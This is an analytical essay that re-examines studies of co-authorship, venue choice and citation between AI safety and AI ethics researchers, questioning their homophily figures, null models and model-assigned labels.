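The homophily figures fairly clearly come from a network with two labels. In such a network, the overall figure can be calculated from the figures for the two sides. Here the calculation gives 83.1%, the overall figure Roytburg and Miller report. They also report all three figures after removing the 100, 200, 300 and 400 best-connected authors, and do the same for the paper network. The calculation matches the reported figure in all ten cases, to within rounding, which would be very unlikely if there were a third label.

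The calculation therefore either excluded the mixed authors or assigned each of them to one field. If it excluded them, the 83.1% describes 2,236 specialists and omits the people most likely to connect the two fields.

But under the published rules, the network can't have contained only pure authors. A pure author has never written a paper that matches one of the other side's keywords. A paper written by a pure safety author and a pure ethics author would therefore have to match neither list, and the collection contains no such papers. A network of pure authors would have no links between the sides and a homophily of 100%, but Roytburg and Miller found that about 17% of links cross.

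They must therefore have put the mixed authors on one side or the other, perhaps according to which side's keywords appeared more often. Or they may have used the language model's categories. Silva, who reclassified many of the same papers, found three categories in the data (ethics, safety and explainability) and notes that Roytburg and Miller merge the last two, which would also leave two labels.

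Roytburg and Miller can't be right that the collaborations in the 83.1% are between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics" if half the people in the network have used the vocabulary of both. Someone who matched nine safety keywords and eight ethics keywords could count as a safety author, and each of their papers with another safety author would then count as evidence of separation.

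Whichever rule Roytburg and Miller used to label authors, the labels come from the authors' papers. Co-authors share at least one paper, which pushes both towards the same label, so their labels will tend to match even if nobody prefers to write with their own side.

A simplified case gives an idea of the size of this effect. Suppose two people have written two papers each, including one they wrote together. Each of the three papers leans towards safety or ethics at random, some more strongly than others, and each person is labelled with the side their two papers favour overall. One time in three, the joint paper has the strongest lean and determines both labels. Otherwise, the labels match half the time by chance. The two people therefore get the same label two times in three, whereas the usual baseline is one in two. With a baseline of two thirds, homophily of 83.1% gives a coefficient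 of about 0.49 rather than 0.66.

The real baseline could be higher or lower. Two people who publish everything together will always have the same label, while two prolific authors with a single joint paper will hardly affect each other's labels. Mistakes in the labels would have the opposite effect, making the groups look less separate than they are. So 0.66 is a rough figure, and 0.49 only illustrates how much it might change.

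Roytburg and Miller ran 1,000 randomisations for each of their null models and found homophily well above chance under both. Neither model accounts for the shared papers, because neither keeps labels and co-authorships tied to the same papers. A better test would shuffle the labels among the papers, keep each paper's authors the same, and then recompute each author's label. The version published in July 2026 links to the code and data, so somebody else could run this test.

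### Whether a few people hold the fields together

Roytburg and Miller also argue that the connection between safety and ethics depends on a small number of people and would fall apart without them. They took pairs made up of one safety author and one ethics author, and found the shortest chain of co-authors between the two. They then counted how many of these chains pass through the top authors in the network. The top 1% of authors carry 58.0% of the chains, and the top 5% carry 88.1%. (The abstract attributes "more than 85%" of the connections to 5% of papers, but the matching figure in the results is for authors.)

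This sounds alarming until we compare it with the null models:

| Authors removed | Top 1%: real network | Top 1%: labels shuffled | Top 1%: links rewired | Top 5%: real network | Top 5%: labels shuffled | Top 5%: links rewired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| 50 | 13.2% | 14.1% | 3.6% | 84.9% | 82.5% | 63.4% |
| 100 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
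| 200 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

When the safety and ethics labels are shuffled among the researchers, the top 1% still carry 52.9% of the chains, so randomly chosen groups would depend on the same few people almost as heavily. With the real labels, the share is about five percentage points higher for the top 1% and less than two points higher for the top 5%. Both differences are statistically significant but small.

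The gap is larger when the comparison network has random links, where the top 1% carry 38.3%, so the real network depends more on central people than a network with random partners would. But this would probably be true of almost any scientific field, divided or not, because researchers work in laboratories and regular teams.

The evidence for fragility is weaker still. Roytburg and Miller stress that the chains through the top 1% "vanish entirely" once they remove the 100 best-connected authors. The same happens in both null models, most likely for a trivial reason. The top 1% of 4,564 people is about 46, so removing the 100 best-connected authors probably removes all of them.

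They also write that connectivity drops at a rate that "far outpaces" the null models. Their table contradicts this for the top 5%, where removing 200 authors lowers the share by 37 percentage points in the real network, compared with 39 with shuffled labels and 59 with rewired links. For the top 1%, the first 50 removals lower the share somewhat more in the real network, by 45 points, compared with 39 with shuffled labels and 35 with rewired links. But the remaining share, 13.2%, is not significantly different from chance.

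The share of chains passing through top authors is a poor measure of fragility, because it would fall whether the network broke apart or people became connected through other routes. A better measure would be the number of safety–ethics pairs with no chain left between them after the top authors are removed, which the table doesn't give.

The effect of the removals on homophily is better evidence for Roytburg and Miller's view. Overall homophily rises from 83.1% to 85.8% without the top 100 authors, 89.7% without the top 200 and 90.7% without the top 400. With the top 400 removed, about 9% of the remaining links cross between the sides, down from 17%, and the coefficient rises from 0.66 to about 0.81. We would not expect such a rise if labels had nothing to do with who works with whom. The best-connected authors account for a disproportionate share of the collaboration between safety and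 ethics.

These researchers publish a lot, so they have had more opportunities to work with all sorts of people. Their departure would not cut the fields off from each other. Even with 400 of them removed, nearly one link in ten still joins the two sides.

### How far apart the two sides are

Co-authors are one step apart in the network, and people who share a co-author but have not written together are two steps apart. Only pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher are counted here, and 16.9% of them are within five steps of each other. Roytburg and Miller would expect 21.5% if the labels were random, and they think the lower figure confirms the schism.

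The comparison looks different beside the figures for pairs on the same side, which Roytburg and Miller give in an appendix:

| Within | Safety–safety | Ethics–ethics | Safety–ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 steps | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 steps | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

At both five and seven steps, an ethics researcher is more likely to be connected to a given safety researcher than to a given fellow ethics researcher. Three steps is the only distance at which safety–ethics pairs are the least connected, as one would expect of two separate camps.

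Roytburg and Miller miss this because they compare the safety–ethics figure with the average of the two same-side figures. At five steps, that average (19.3%) is higher than the safety–ethics figure (16.9%) only because safety researchers are so well connected to each other. At seven steps, the difference is one percentage point and no longer statistically significant.

The pattern suggests that ethics researchers are scattered. Many probably work alone or in small teams, in departments of law, philosophy or social science as well as computer science, so few chains of co-authorship connect them to other researchers. Roytburg and Miller didn't test this explanation. If it is correct, safety and ethics researchers are far apart partly because ethics researchers are far from everyone, including each other.

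The expected figure of 21.5% also looks too high. Shuffling labels among a fixed set of people should, on average, give the connection rate for all pairs of those people. For the 1,233 pure safety and 1,003 pure ethics authors, the rates in the table average about 18.6%. The average would reach 21.5% only if more than four fifths of the authors were on the safety side.

The most likely explanation is that the shuffled labels also went to mixed authors, who tend to have more papers and therefore more connections than specialists. If so, 16.9% should be compared with roughly 18.6%, which shrinks the gap from 4.6 percentage points to about 1.7. This estimate is again calculated from published figures, and rerunning the code could settle the question.

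Roytburg and Miller also use a measure of distance that treats people who have written many papers together as closer than people who have written one. They concede that the average distances are similar within and between the sides, though safety–ethics pairs tend to be slightly further apart. A distance of 6.0 covers 80% of the connected safety–safety pairs, and covering the same share of safety–ethics pairs takes a longer distance.

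Together, the two kinds of evidence suggest that researchers in these fields don't often write papers with each other, but are not unusually far apart when linked through chains of co-authors. But such chains form much more easily than joint papers do. Someone five steps away is a stranger, and there is no particular reason to think that a method or an argument would spread through a chain that long.

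### A closer look at the safety side

Roytburg and Miller's collection leaves out much of what catastrophic-risk researchers read, because it contains no preprints or blog posts. Two social science doctoral students at Columbia University instead chose 200 papers from 2015 to 2025 by hand for *What holds AI safety together?*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum popular with catastrophic-risk researchers. They aimed to include the papers that people in the field regard as its canon. They began with landmark papers, followed discussions on social media and forums, and checked their selection against four reading lists, including a Harvard syllabus and the references in a textbook by Dan Hendrycks.

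The 200 papers have 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. Links connect co-authors, as in Roytburg and Miller's author network. The students reduced the weight of links from papers with many authors by dividing each link by the square root of the number of co-authors a person has on the paper. A paper with thirty authors still adds about 80 times as much weight as a paper with two, because it has 435 links that each count for about 0.19.

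More than 95% of the authors belong to a single component, meaning that a chain of co-authors connects any two of them. The students take this as a sign of a "densely connected community". *Academic collaboration on large language model studies increases overall* (2024) maps collaboration between institutions and finds that the largest component holds 78% of the links. The two percentages are only roughly comparable, because the second counts links instead of authors.

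However, a single component is weak evidence of a close community, because one joint paper is enough to merge two large groups that otherwise have no connection. The students also searched for the work of prominent researchers, who tend to write with many people, and this makes a single component more likely.

They found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced more of the papers than any other institutions, but are less central in the network than the leading universities because they collaborate less with outsiders. The people who connect universities and companies have often moved between them in mid-career. Authors with more than one affiliation make up less than 10% of the network, but over 60% of the top quarter of authors ranked by how often they lie on the shortest co-authorship chains between others.

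The method may explain part of that result. The students looked for affiliations across all the papers in their collection, so someone with several papers has more chances to appear with two employers. That person also has more co-authors, which alone makes them more central. Separating the two effects would require comparing people with the same number of papers.

The students report an assortativity of 0.087 by type of institution. This is close to zero, so universities, companies and non-profits collaborate across types almost as often as they would if they chose partners at random. The students conclude that AI safety is more a "trading zone" than a unified field, with different kinds of institution exchanging knowledge, money and computing power while staying independent.

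The 0.087 can't be compared directly with the 0.66 for safety and ethics, because the nodes in one network are institutions and in the other they are people. A large university may contain safety researchers of every kind, which makes institutions look better mixed than the individuals inside them. The gap between the two figures therefore doesn't establish that subject divides researchers far more than employer does.

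Readers of the post mostly objected to the sample. One pointed out that MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers, had contributed to about 185 papers. Including similar programmes would bring the total to perhaps 400 or 500. The same reader suggested that universities might look central only because the programmes borrow mentors from other institutions. The students agreed this was possible and added that fellows might list their graduate school as their affiliation.

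Another commenter, josh l, called 200 papers "a narrow base" and noted that the choice of reading lists shapes the conclusions. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, one of the 200, has around 5,000 citations. The commenter also wanted to see a citation network. The students replied that they had considered one but found no convincing way to adjust for a paper's age in such a fast-moving field. They also thought citations were harder to interpret than joint papers.

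The choice of papers matters even more when studying how the groups relate. A collection that starts from what safety researchers read will include fairness researchers only if safety researchers already read their work. The students' network is therefore some evidence of how people in AI safety work together, but almost no evidence of how often they work with people outside it.

Northeastern University's *Network and Semantics Analysis of the AI Ethics Field* is a project to chart co-authorship and citation among AI ethics papers, using philosophy and humanities archives as well as preprints. Those sources should cover many ethics researchers who never publish at a machine-learning conference.

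The Columbia students also hope to add a comparison case, such as another area of computer science or research on making AI more capable. Such a comparison is at least as necessary for interpreting the coefficient of 0.66 for safety and ethics.

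## Which researchers the studies count as "safety"

Whether safety and ethics researchers keep apart depends partly on who counts as a safety researcher. Silva and Serena Oduro re-sorted many of the papers in Roytburg and Miller's study using a narrower definition of safety. They found that most of the papers the study counted as safety are not about catastrophes, or even about the highly capable AI systems that might cause one.

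Robustness accounts for much of the difference. Roytburg and Miller told their language model that safety means keeping advanced systems reliable and under control, and they listed robustness and interpretability (working out what happens inside a neural network) alongside avoiding catastrophe. Their keywords include "distributional shift" and "formal verification", which many people study without thinking about catastrophe. The two acknowledge that different categories could have produced different results.

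Roytburg and Miller's safety group includes research on image classifiers but leaves out fairness, so it fits neither of the meanings of "AI safety" that Harding and Kirk-Giannini distinguish. One meaning covers every kind of harm, which would include fairness. The other covers only catastrophes, which would exclude most research on image classifiers.

### A narrower definition

Silva and Oduro used only main-track papers, which leaves out workshops. Four of their ten conferences cover machine learning in general, three cover language processing, and three cover ethics (FAccT, AIES and the much smaller EAAMO). A language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, read each title and abstract and chose one of four classes:

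- AI ethics, meaning harm that AI systems do to people and groups, such as discrimination or loss of privacy
- AI safety, meaning work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misuse, loss of control and catastrophe
- reliability and explanation, which covers robustness and uncertainty in narrower models or models already in use
- general machine learning, for everything else

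This definition of safety comes from AI companies' policies on what they will do if a model becomes dangerous. Few of those policies have a threshold for discrimination, although NVIDIA's and Cohere's cover it.

The rules for borderline papers split robustness research, counting attacks on image classifiers as reliability and attacks on chatbots as safety. A researcher who switched from one to the other around 2023 would be counted in a different field, even if their methods stayed the same. Privacy research is also split. Training methods that protect people's data count as ethics, while attacks that extract data from a language model count as safety.

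The first pass kept all 8,374 papers that might be about ethics or safety. In the second pass, a newer version of the model rechecked these with longer instructions and dropped those in which ethics or safety was only a side note. This left 4,226 of 5,202 ethics papers and 2,182 of 3,172 safety papers. The total of 6,408 is close to the 6,442 in Roytburg and Miller's collection, though the contents differ a lot.

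To check the labels, Silva and Oduro had a second model, Gemma 4, repeat both passes on samples of 400 and 454 papers. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. In the first pass, the models agreed on whether to keep a paper 98% of the time (kappa 0.89).

The least reliable label is the second-pass judgement of how central the concern is to a paper. The two models agreed on 85% of papers, but kappa was only 0.46, because most papers pass and two lenient raters will often agree by chance. One of the two authors then reviewed the disputed papers and agreed with the main model in 29 of 34 cases. This gives the main model's labels some support, but nobody checked the papers on which both models agreed, and both might be wrong about some of them. The label affects the count of safety papers more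 than the count of ethics papers, because the second pass removed 31% of safety candidates and 19% of ethics candidates.

### What the 1,882 "safety" papers were about

Roytburg and Miller took 5,446 papers from conferences that both studies cover, and Silva and Oduro matched 4,317 of them by title. Roytburg and Miller had labelled 1,882 of the matched papers as safety. Silva and Oduro's first pass sorted these as follows, with the counts calculated from the published percentages:

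| Silva and Oduro's class | Share | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety of highly capable systems | 27.3% | about 514 |
| Reliability and explanation | 31.0% | about 583 |
| General machine learning | 32.1% | about 604 |
| Ethics | 9.6% | about 181 |

The biggest group is general machine learning. According to Silva and Oduro, these papers use safety vocabulary in a different sense. For example, in "conservative" reinforcement learning, a program learns to avoid actions that its training data barely cover. Roytburg and Miller's model may have misclassified some of these papers, but their two annotators agreed with it on more than 90% of the decisions they checked, so most of the difference probably comes from the definitions.

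The ethics labels matched the second reading much more often than the safety labels did. Of the 2,091 papers that Roytburg and Miller labelled ethics, 81% were also labelled ethics on the second reading. Agreement was above 95% for papers from FAccT and AIES, compared with 37% for those from NeurIPS.

Comparing two groups using these labels therefore means comparing a fairly clean ethics group with a broad mixture of technical researchers. If you drew two of the 1,882 papers at random, there would be about a 7% chance that both concern highly capable systems and a 53% chance that neither does. Co-authorship links aren't random, but many of those counted as "safety with safety" must join people who work on neither frontier models nor catastrophes.

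The ethics group is also broader than fairness, which makes up 42% of Silva and Oduro's ethics papers, with privacy and surveillance making up another 23%. If fairness has the same share in the matched set, a pair of one "safety" and one "ethics" paper would have about a 9% chance of pairing frontier safety with fairness.

The direction of this bias is unclear. Robustness researchers who also work on fairness would make the safety group look closer to ethics than catastrophic-risk researchers really are, while a large number of technical researchers with no interest in ethics would make it look further away. Recalculating the co-authorship network with Silva and Oduro's four classes would show which effect is stronger, and would be much more useful than another study with two labels.

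### Fast growth in a few years

On the narrow definition, safety grew from 34 papers in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5% to 6.4% of accepted papers. It grew fastest between 2023 and 2024, from 160 papers to 580. Ethics grew from 318 papers to 1,213 over the same period, but its share stayed between roughly 5% and 7% because the conferences were growing too. Safety overtook ethics in 2025 by only 69 papers, and judging the weakest label differently could reverse the order.

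Nearly 60% of Silva and Oduro's safety papers date from 2025. Roytburg and Miller's network includes no 2025 papers from NeurIPS or ICML, which published 43% of the 2025 papers in Silva and Oduro's collection. The network therefore misses much of the period in which frontier safety became a large research area, and repeating the analysis with those papers might give quite different results.

The topics have changed as well. In 2020, more than half of the safety papers were about understanding how models work. By 2025, 60% were in areas such as attacking models, defending them, constraining them or testing them for threats. The share on agent foundations, the theory of how an ideal decision-maker would behave, fell from 17.6% to 0.6%. Silva and Oduro write that the topic almost disappeared, but the percentages imply that it grew from 6 papers to about 8 at these conferences while other topics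 grew much faster.

### How the choice of venue widens the gap

Almost all the safety papers (97.1%) appeared at the general machine-learning and language conferences, and only 63 appeared at the three ethics conferences. Ethics papers are increasingly published at the general conferences too. The share of ethics papers at ethics conferences fell from 40% in 2020–22 to 32% in 2023–25.

This creates a problem for a study that samples each field's papers from its own venues. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used the proceedings of FAccT and AIES for ethics. For safety, they started with the 383 papers from their earlier review and added 1,397 from laboratories and individual researchers. These additions make up 78% of the safety collection, so it contains more catastrophic-risk work than a set of conference papers would.

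But both choices probably exaggerate the contrast between the fields. Silva and Oduro report that nearly half of the ethics papers at NeurIPS and ICML concern privacy, which is often a technical subject. Ethics papers at FAccT and AIES are more often about governance, accountability and the participation of affected people. Leaving out the general conferences therefore removes much of the ethics research that most resembles safety research.

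### Different kinds of evidence

Roytburg and Miller describe the empirical standards of safety and ethics as "almost entirely disjoint". Silva and Oduro recorded the methods and evidence in each paper, and their figures don't support anything that strong:

| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Analysis of model internals | 37.6% | 2.2% |
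| Attacks on models | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Human studies | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Data from participants | 1.1% | 9.8% |
| Systems in use | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Most papers in both fields rely on automated metrics. Ethics papers draw on people and working systems far more often than safety papers do, but still not very often.

Part of the contrast follows from the definitions. Interpretability makes up 35% of the safety class and red teaming (searching a system for failures as an adversary would) makes up 19%, so safety papers naturally examine model internals and attack models more often. The near absence of human studies is more informative, because the definition allows for them. A safety researcher could, for example, test whether users can tell when a chatbot is deceiving them. One expert interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* said the field does not yet accept human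 studies as a necessary part of evaluation.

### The argument about race

Silva and Oduro sorted papers to test an argument about race. It draws on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who holds that the modern Western idea of the human takes white, middle-class man to stand for everybody. They think the usual definition of AI safety does the same. In their view, loss of control over AI counts as a catastrophe because it would affect the people whom that idea of the human protects. Discrimination against Black people in health care or hiring is classed as bias and left to another field, however much damage it does.

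They predicted that research on racial harm would stay out of the venues where safety papers appear, that safety researchers would measure models instead of studying people, deployed systems or audits, and that researchers would describe racial harm as bias rather than as a safety problem. They also stated what would refute each prediction.

All three predictions held. Of the 254 papers that focused on race, 139 appeared at the three ethics conferences, which published 2.5% of the papers in the collection. Only three described racial harm in safety terms, even though some of the others were about harm caused by toxicity filters. Among the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black or African-diaspora communities.

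Silva and Oduro's rules made some of this likely from the start, because they class research on social bias in language models as ethics unless a paper treats it mainly as a problem of frontier safety. They acknowledge that this makes "race research is ethics" partly true by construction, so they offer three measures they consider independent of the labels. Venue and vocabulary do not use the division between ethics and safety, but the third measure, how often safety papers mention race, does, because the rules have already moved most studies of racial bias out of the safety class.

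The figures on harm in general need the same caution. About 11% of safety papers mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. But Silva and Oduro define ethics as research on such harm, and they don't count catastrophic risk alone as a mention of it. A paper on preventing AI from helping with biological weapons could therefore count as not mentioning harm to people.

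Their best evidence is a small group of 91 safety papers that test models for harmful or untrustworthy behaviour. That category explicitly includes biased and unfair outputs, so a definition that excluded bias can't explain why none of the 91 papers treats race as more than incidental.

Silva and Oduro conclude that the line between catastrophe and bias "follows whose harm is at stake", not how severe the harm is. Their counts are consistent with that, but they didn't measure severity. The counts are also consistent with a more ordinary explanation, that people who study discrimination use the terms and conferences of the field that developed around it.

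### Where catastrophic-risk researchers publish

The 28 safety papers mentioned earlier consist of 14 on scheming and deception, 11 on tests for dangerous capabilities, two on control and one on biological risk. Silva and Oduro treat these as the field's whole output on catastrophic risk, which seems too strict. Other topics grew out of the same worry, including:

- scalable oversight, or how people could supervise systems more capable than themselves (113 papers)
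- agent foundations (37)
- monitoring (18)
- "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study them (3)

Adding these brings the total to 199, or 9% of the safety papers. Some work on interpretability has the same motive, too.

Many catastrophic-risk researchers post their work online instead. In *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), Kirchner and colleagues write that people in the field share ideas across different media to exchange information faster, which makes the field hard for newcomers to enter. *Unintentional AI safety research*, a LessWrong post, cites a 2022 survey in which about half the respondents called the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for the field, their main platform for sharing research. The survey predates the surge in conference papers, so that share may have changed.

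Some safety researchers avoid conferences partly because publishing there is slow. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, complains that even the fastest conferences take about three months. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, reported other explanations from safety researchers outside universities. They said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, and were too busy.

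The first of those explanations is the most worrying for anyone who hopes ideas will spread between the fields, because researchers who already work with their whole intended audience have little reason to write for fairness researchers or to read them. The Alignment Forum also restricts membership to people whom existing members trust, and a job in alignment is not enough. Transformer has a stake in the subject because its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funds much of the field's work, but the article is unflattering to that field.

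*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024) describes a community that holds together without conferences. Ahmed and colleagues write that its members share values and ways of producing knowledge, and that many came to the subject through effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk. They examine four practices that sustain the group: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. Only the research papers routinely have reference lists that a citation study can use. A student might join the field through a career adviser and learn its arguments on a forum, and neither step would appear in any of the networks.

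Ahmed and colleagues deliberately exclude AI ethics, so their work can't show whether fairness researchers are any less close-knit. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on their account to warn about heavy reliance on trust and reputation. It proposes that researchers document their methods and share their materials publicly so that outsiders can challenge their claims.

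### How large the field can look

Counts of safety research differ by more than a factor of ten. ETO's *AI safety*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University, counts 11,829 English-language articles from 2019 to 2024 with at least one author at an American organisation, or 21% of the world total. That implies about 56,000 articles worldwide. Silva and Oduro's ten conferences had 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025. The Observatory doesn't limit its count to those conferences, but a gap that large probably also reflects a broader definition of safety.

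In the LessWrong post *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, a former quantitative trader describes a count from 2026 that lies between the two. The trader asked the language model Claude to find safety papers and reading lists, which produced about 350 papers, and then gathered some 8,000 papers that cited at least three of these. Claude read those it was confident were about safety. The database now holds close to 4,000 papers, including many preprints that conference counts miss, though the trader says blog posts are still underrepresented.

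The database has much the same drawback as the Columbia students' 200 papers when used to study who cites whom. Its citation search could add a later fairness paper only if that paper already cited three works from the safety list.

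## Who cites whom

Nobody seems to have published a count of how often fairness, robustness and catastrophic-risk papers cite one another. The nearest evidence comes from a study of references between ethics and safety papers, two maps that group papers by citation, and the reference lists of two influential safety agendas. Most ethics and safety papers don't mention the other field, and those that do rarely discuss it. On the maps, robustness research and writing about catastrophic risk also seem further apart than one would expect of two topics that are both called "safety".

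The data needed to count citations among the three groups have been available for years. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety: state of the field through quantitative lens*, searched publication databases for eleven topics, including fairness, adversarial robustness, distribution shift and value alignment. They counted the papers on each topic but not the citations between them.

Roytburg and Miller studied who writes papers together in AI safety and AI ethics, and their study contains no citation data. But Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, a conference paper about the competing meanings of "AI alignment", write that the study found high "citation homophily". Readers could easily conclude that someone has measured citations between the two fields. Jha and colleagues use the result to argue that conferences should have separate pools of reviewers for different kinds of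 alignment research. Co-authorship patterns are reasonable evidence of separate expertise, but they can't show whether the groups read each other. Separate pools might even reduce citations between the groups, since reviewers tend to recommend work they know.

### How often ethics and safety papers mention each other

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 3,555 papers, about half from the ethics conferences FAccT and AIES and half from safety research. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, classified each paper by whether it referred to the other field. By this measure, 75% of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never did.

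Without a comparison, it is hard to say whether these figures are high. The share of speech-recognition papers that never mention robotics might be just as large.

The figures are also shares of papers, not of citations. Suppose every safety paper had 50 references, each with a 1% chance of being an ethics paper. About 40% of safety papers would then cite at least one ethics paper, which matches the observed figure, even though only 1% of citations went to ethics. Real citations cluster in certain papers, so the true share of citations could well be higher, but we can't calculate it from these percentages.

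It is also unclear what counts as a reference to the other field. A fairness paper might cite a method for defending image classifiers against attack, and whether this counts as a reference to "AI safety" depends on how the model applies the term. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe a human check of the model's other scores, but not of this yes-or-no label.

Safety papers mention ethics more often than ethics papers mention safety. A sentence about bias in an introduction may be enough to count as a mention, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that safety researchers read more widely.

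### Four modes of engagement

The model also scored each paper from 1 to 4 on two scales. *Engagement* is how directly a paper discusses the other field's positions or the tension between the fields. A paper that only names the other field in passing gets a 2, and it must discuss that field's positions to get a 3. *Integration* is how far a paper brings the two fields' concerns together. A paper that uses topics or techniques from both fields only in passing or purely as a method gets a 2, and it must argue explicitly that the fields' concerns are connected to get a 3.

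Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh treated scores of 1 and 2 as low and scores of 3 and 4 as high, which gives four modes:

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Ethics papers | Safety papers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | about 1,690 | about 1,680 | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 24 | 48 | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 21 | 38 | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 26 | 6 | 32 |

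The table covers 3,536 papers, because 19 had no full text online. Some of the counts for each field are calculated from published percentages.

*Radical confrontation* papers reject the other side's framing. For example, some ethics papers argue that people who fear losing control of AI systems assume the systems work much better than they often do. *Compartmentalized coexistence* papers put both fields' concerns side by side without examining how they affect each other. *Critical bridging* papers discuss the disagreements and also work on a shared problem. For example, they might consider whose preferences to use in a safety method that trains models on human preferences.

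The remaining 95.4% of papers are in the *disengagement* mode. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe this mode as "a deliberate refusal to engage", but low scores can't show that anyone refused to engage. Someone writing about how to explain a rejected loan application may have no reason to mention AI takeover.

Many of the disengaged papers do refer to the other field. These make up 21% of all ethics papers and 34% of all safety papers, nearly 1,000 in total. Others may have borrowed something useful. A fairness paper that adopts a training method from robustness research and cites its source, but doesn't discuss how the two fields relate, will get low scores on both measures. The 95.4% therefore shows how rarely papers discuss the relationship between ethics and safety, but is weak evidence of whether either field uses the other's methods.

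### How far to trust the scores

To check the scores, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh themselves annotated all 172 papers that the model had first placed in one of the three rarer modes, plus 100 random papers from the disengaged group. Agreement was moderate at best, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration.

The human annotators then read the model's explanations wherever the scores differed, and changed their own scores if they found the explanation convincing. This raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62. The paper later calls this check "independent human verification", but the final figures measure agreement after the annotators had seen the model's reasons. The initial figures are a better guide to how often a person working alone would give the same score as the model.

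The check also covered a much smaller share of the disengaged papers, only about 3%. If the model mislabelled 2% of the unchecked ones, about 65 papers would belong in other groups, more than the 59 it placed in critical bridging. The general finding would still hold, because more than nine in ten papers would remain disengaged. But the sizes of the three small groups are uncertain, and so are comparisons between them.

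### Where robustness fits

None of the 59 bridging papers or 32 confrontational papers addresses robustness and resistance to attack, compared with 20.2% of the disengaged papers. At that rate, about 12 of the bridging papers would address it, so chance is a very unlikely explanation for finding none. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh conclude that the two fields almost never integrate technical robustness research.

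Part of this result probably comes from how they define bridging. For example, a paper could make a practical connection between robustness and fairness by showing that a defence against adversarial images makes a face-recognition program less accurate for dark-skinned people. But unless it also discussed the positions of AI safety as a field, its engagement score would be low and it couldn't count as bridging.

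The ethics conferences do include papers on such shared topics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh mention work on how changes in data affect fairness, on jailbreaking and on poisoned training data. One of the two researchers sorted the papers by topic, using separate lists of risks and remedies for ethics and for safety. Even among disengaged papers, 17% of the categories assigned to ethics papers came from the safety lists, and 28% of those assigned to safety papers came from the ethics lists. So the groups share quite a few research problems, even where they don't discuss each other.

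Robustness papers are missing from the work that discusses the divide, which is mostly about values and governance. About a quarter of bridging papers and three eighths of confrontational ones deal with reward modelling (training a model to predict what people will approve of), compared with one in ten disengaged papers. The topic attracts both cooperation and hostility because a reward model has to represent somebody's values.

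The pattern is similar for fairness. In the three rarer modes, 42% to 50% of papers address discrimination, exclusion or toxicity as a risk, compared with 35% of disengaged papers. But only 18% to 25% deal with methods for making systems fairer, compared with 30% of disengaged papers. These differences are not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. If they are real, papers that discuss both fields are more likely to mention discrimination as a problem but less likely to deal with ways to reduce it.

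Researchers in these fields also agree more than their public quarrels might suggest. Another language model coded the attitudes that the 163 papers in the rarer modes took to particular risks and remedies. Of the 1,254 attitudes it recorded, 71% were endorsements, 26% were qualified support and only 1.4% were objections. About three quarters of the papers from each field discussed what tests of AI systems can establish. However, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not check this coding against human judgement, and some of the endorsements must concern a paper's own field.

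The study can't show how separate robustness and catastrophic-risk papers are from each other, because both are in the safety half of the collection.

### What citation maps add

Two older studies from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) can help answer this question. Both use the citation clusters in CSET's Map of Science.

Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, looked for clusters of papers on robustness, interpretability and reward learning. They found three robustness clusters, which contained 6,154 papers. By far the largest was almost entirely about adversarial attacks and defences. They left "distributional shift" out of their search terms because the term is common throughout machine learning, so their robustness results lean towards deliberate attacks.

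They also came across a separate cluster of 1,268 papers on AI risks and the future of AI. They estimated that about 41% of these were relevant to AI safety, with the rest on subjects such as the philosophy of intelligence and public attitudes to AI. Its four most-cited works were:

1. *The Singularity Is Near*, Ray Kurzweil's forecast that machines will overtake human intelligence
2. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*
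3. *Superintelligence*, by Nick Bostrom
4. *Mind Children*, a 1988 book by the roboticist Hans Moravec

The second item is surprising because robustness to distribution shift is one of its five problems, yet its citations group it with books about the distant future rather than with the robustness papers. This is some of the best available evidence that robustness and catastrophic-risk researchers were building on different literatures, at least until about 2021. But each paper can belong to only one cluster, so the grouping doesn't rule out citations between the two fields.

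The second study, by Toney and Probasco, covers fairness. It has one cluster on algorithmic fairness and another on gender bias in word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language software uses to represent words. Its 18 clusters on trustworthy AI also include the closest matches to Toner and Acharya's three robustness clusters.

Work on gender bias in word embeddings is fairness research, but it falls outside the map's fairness cluster. Because the map separates fairness researchers who study language from other fairness researchers, its separate cluster for adversarial attacks is only weak evidence of a rift.

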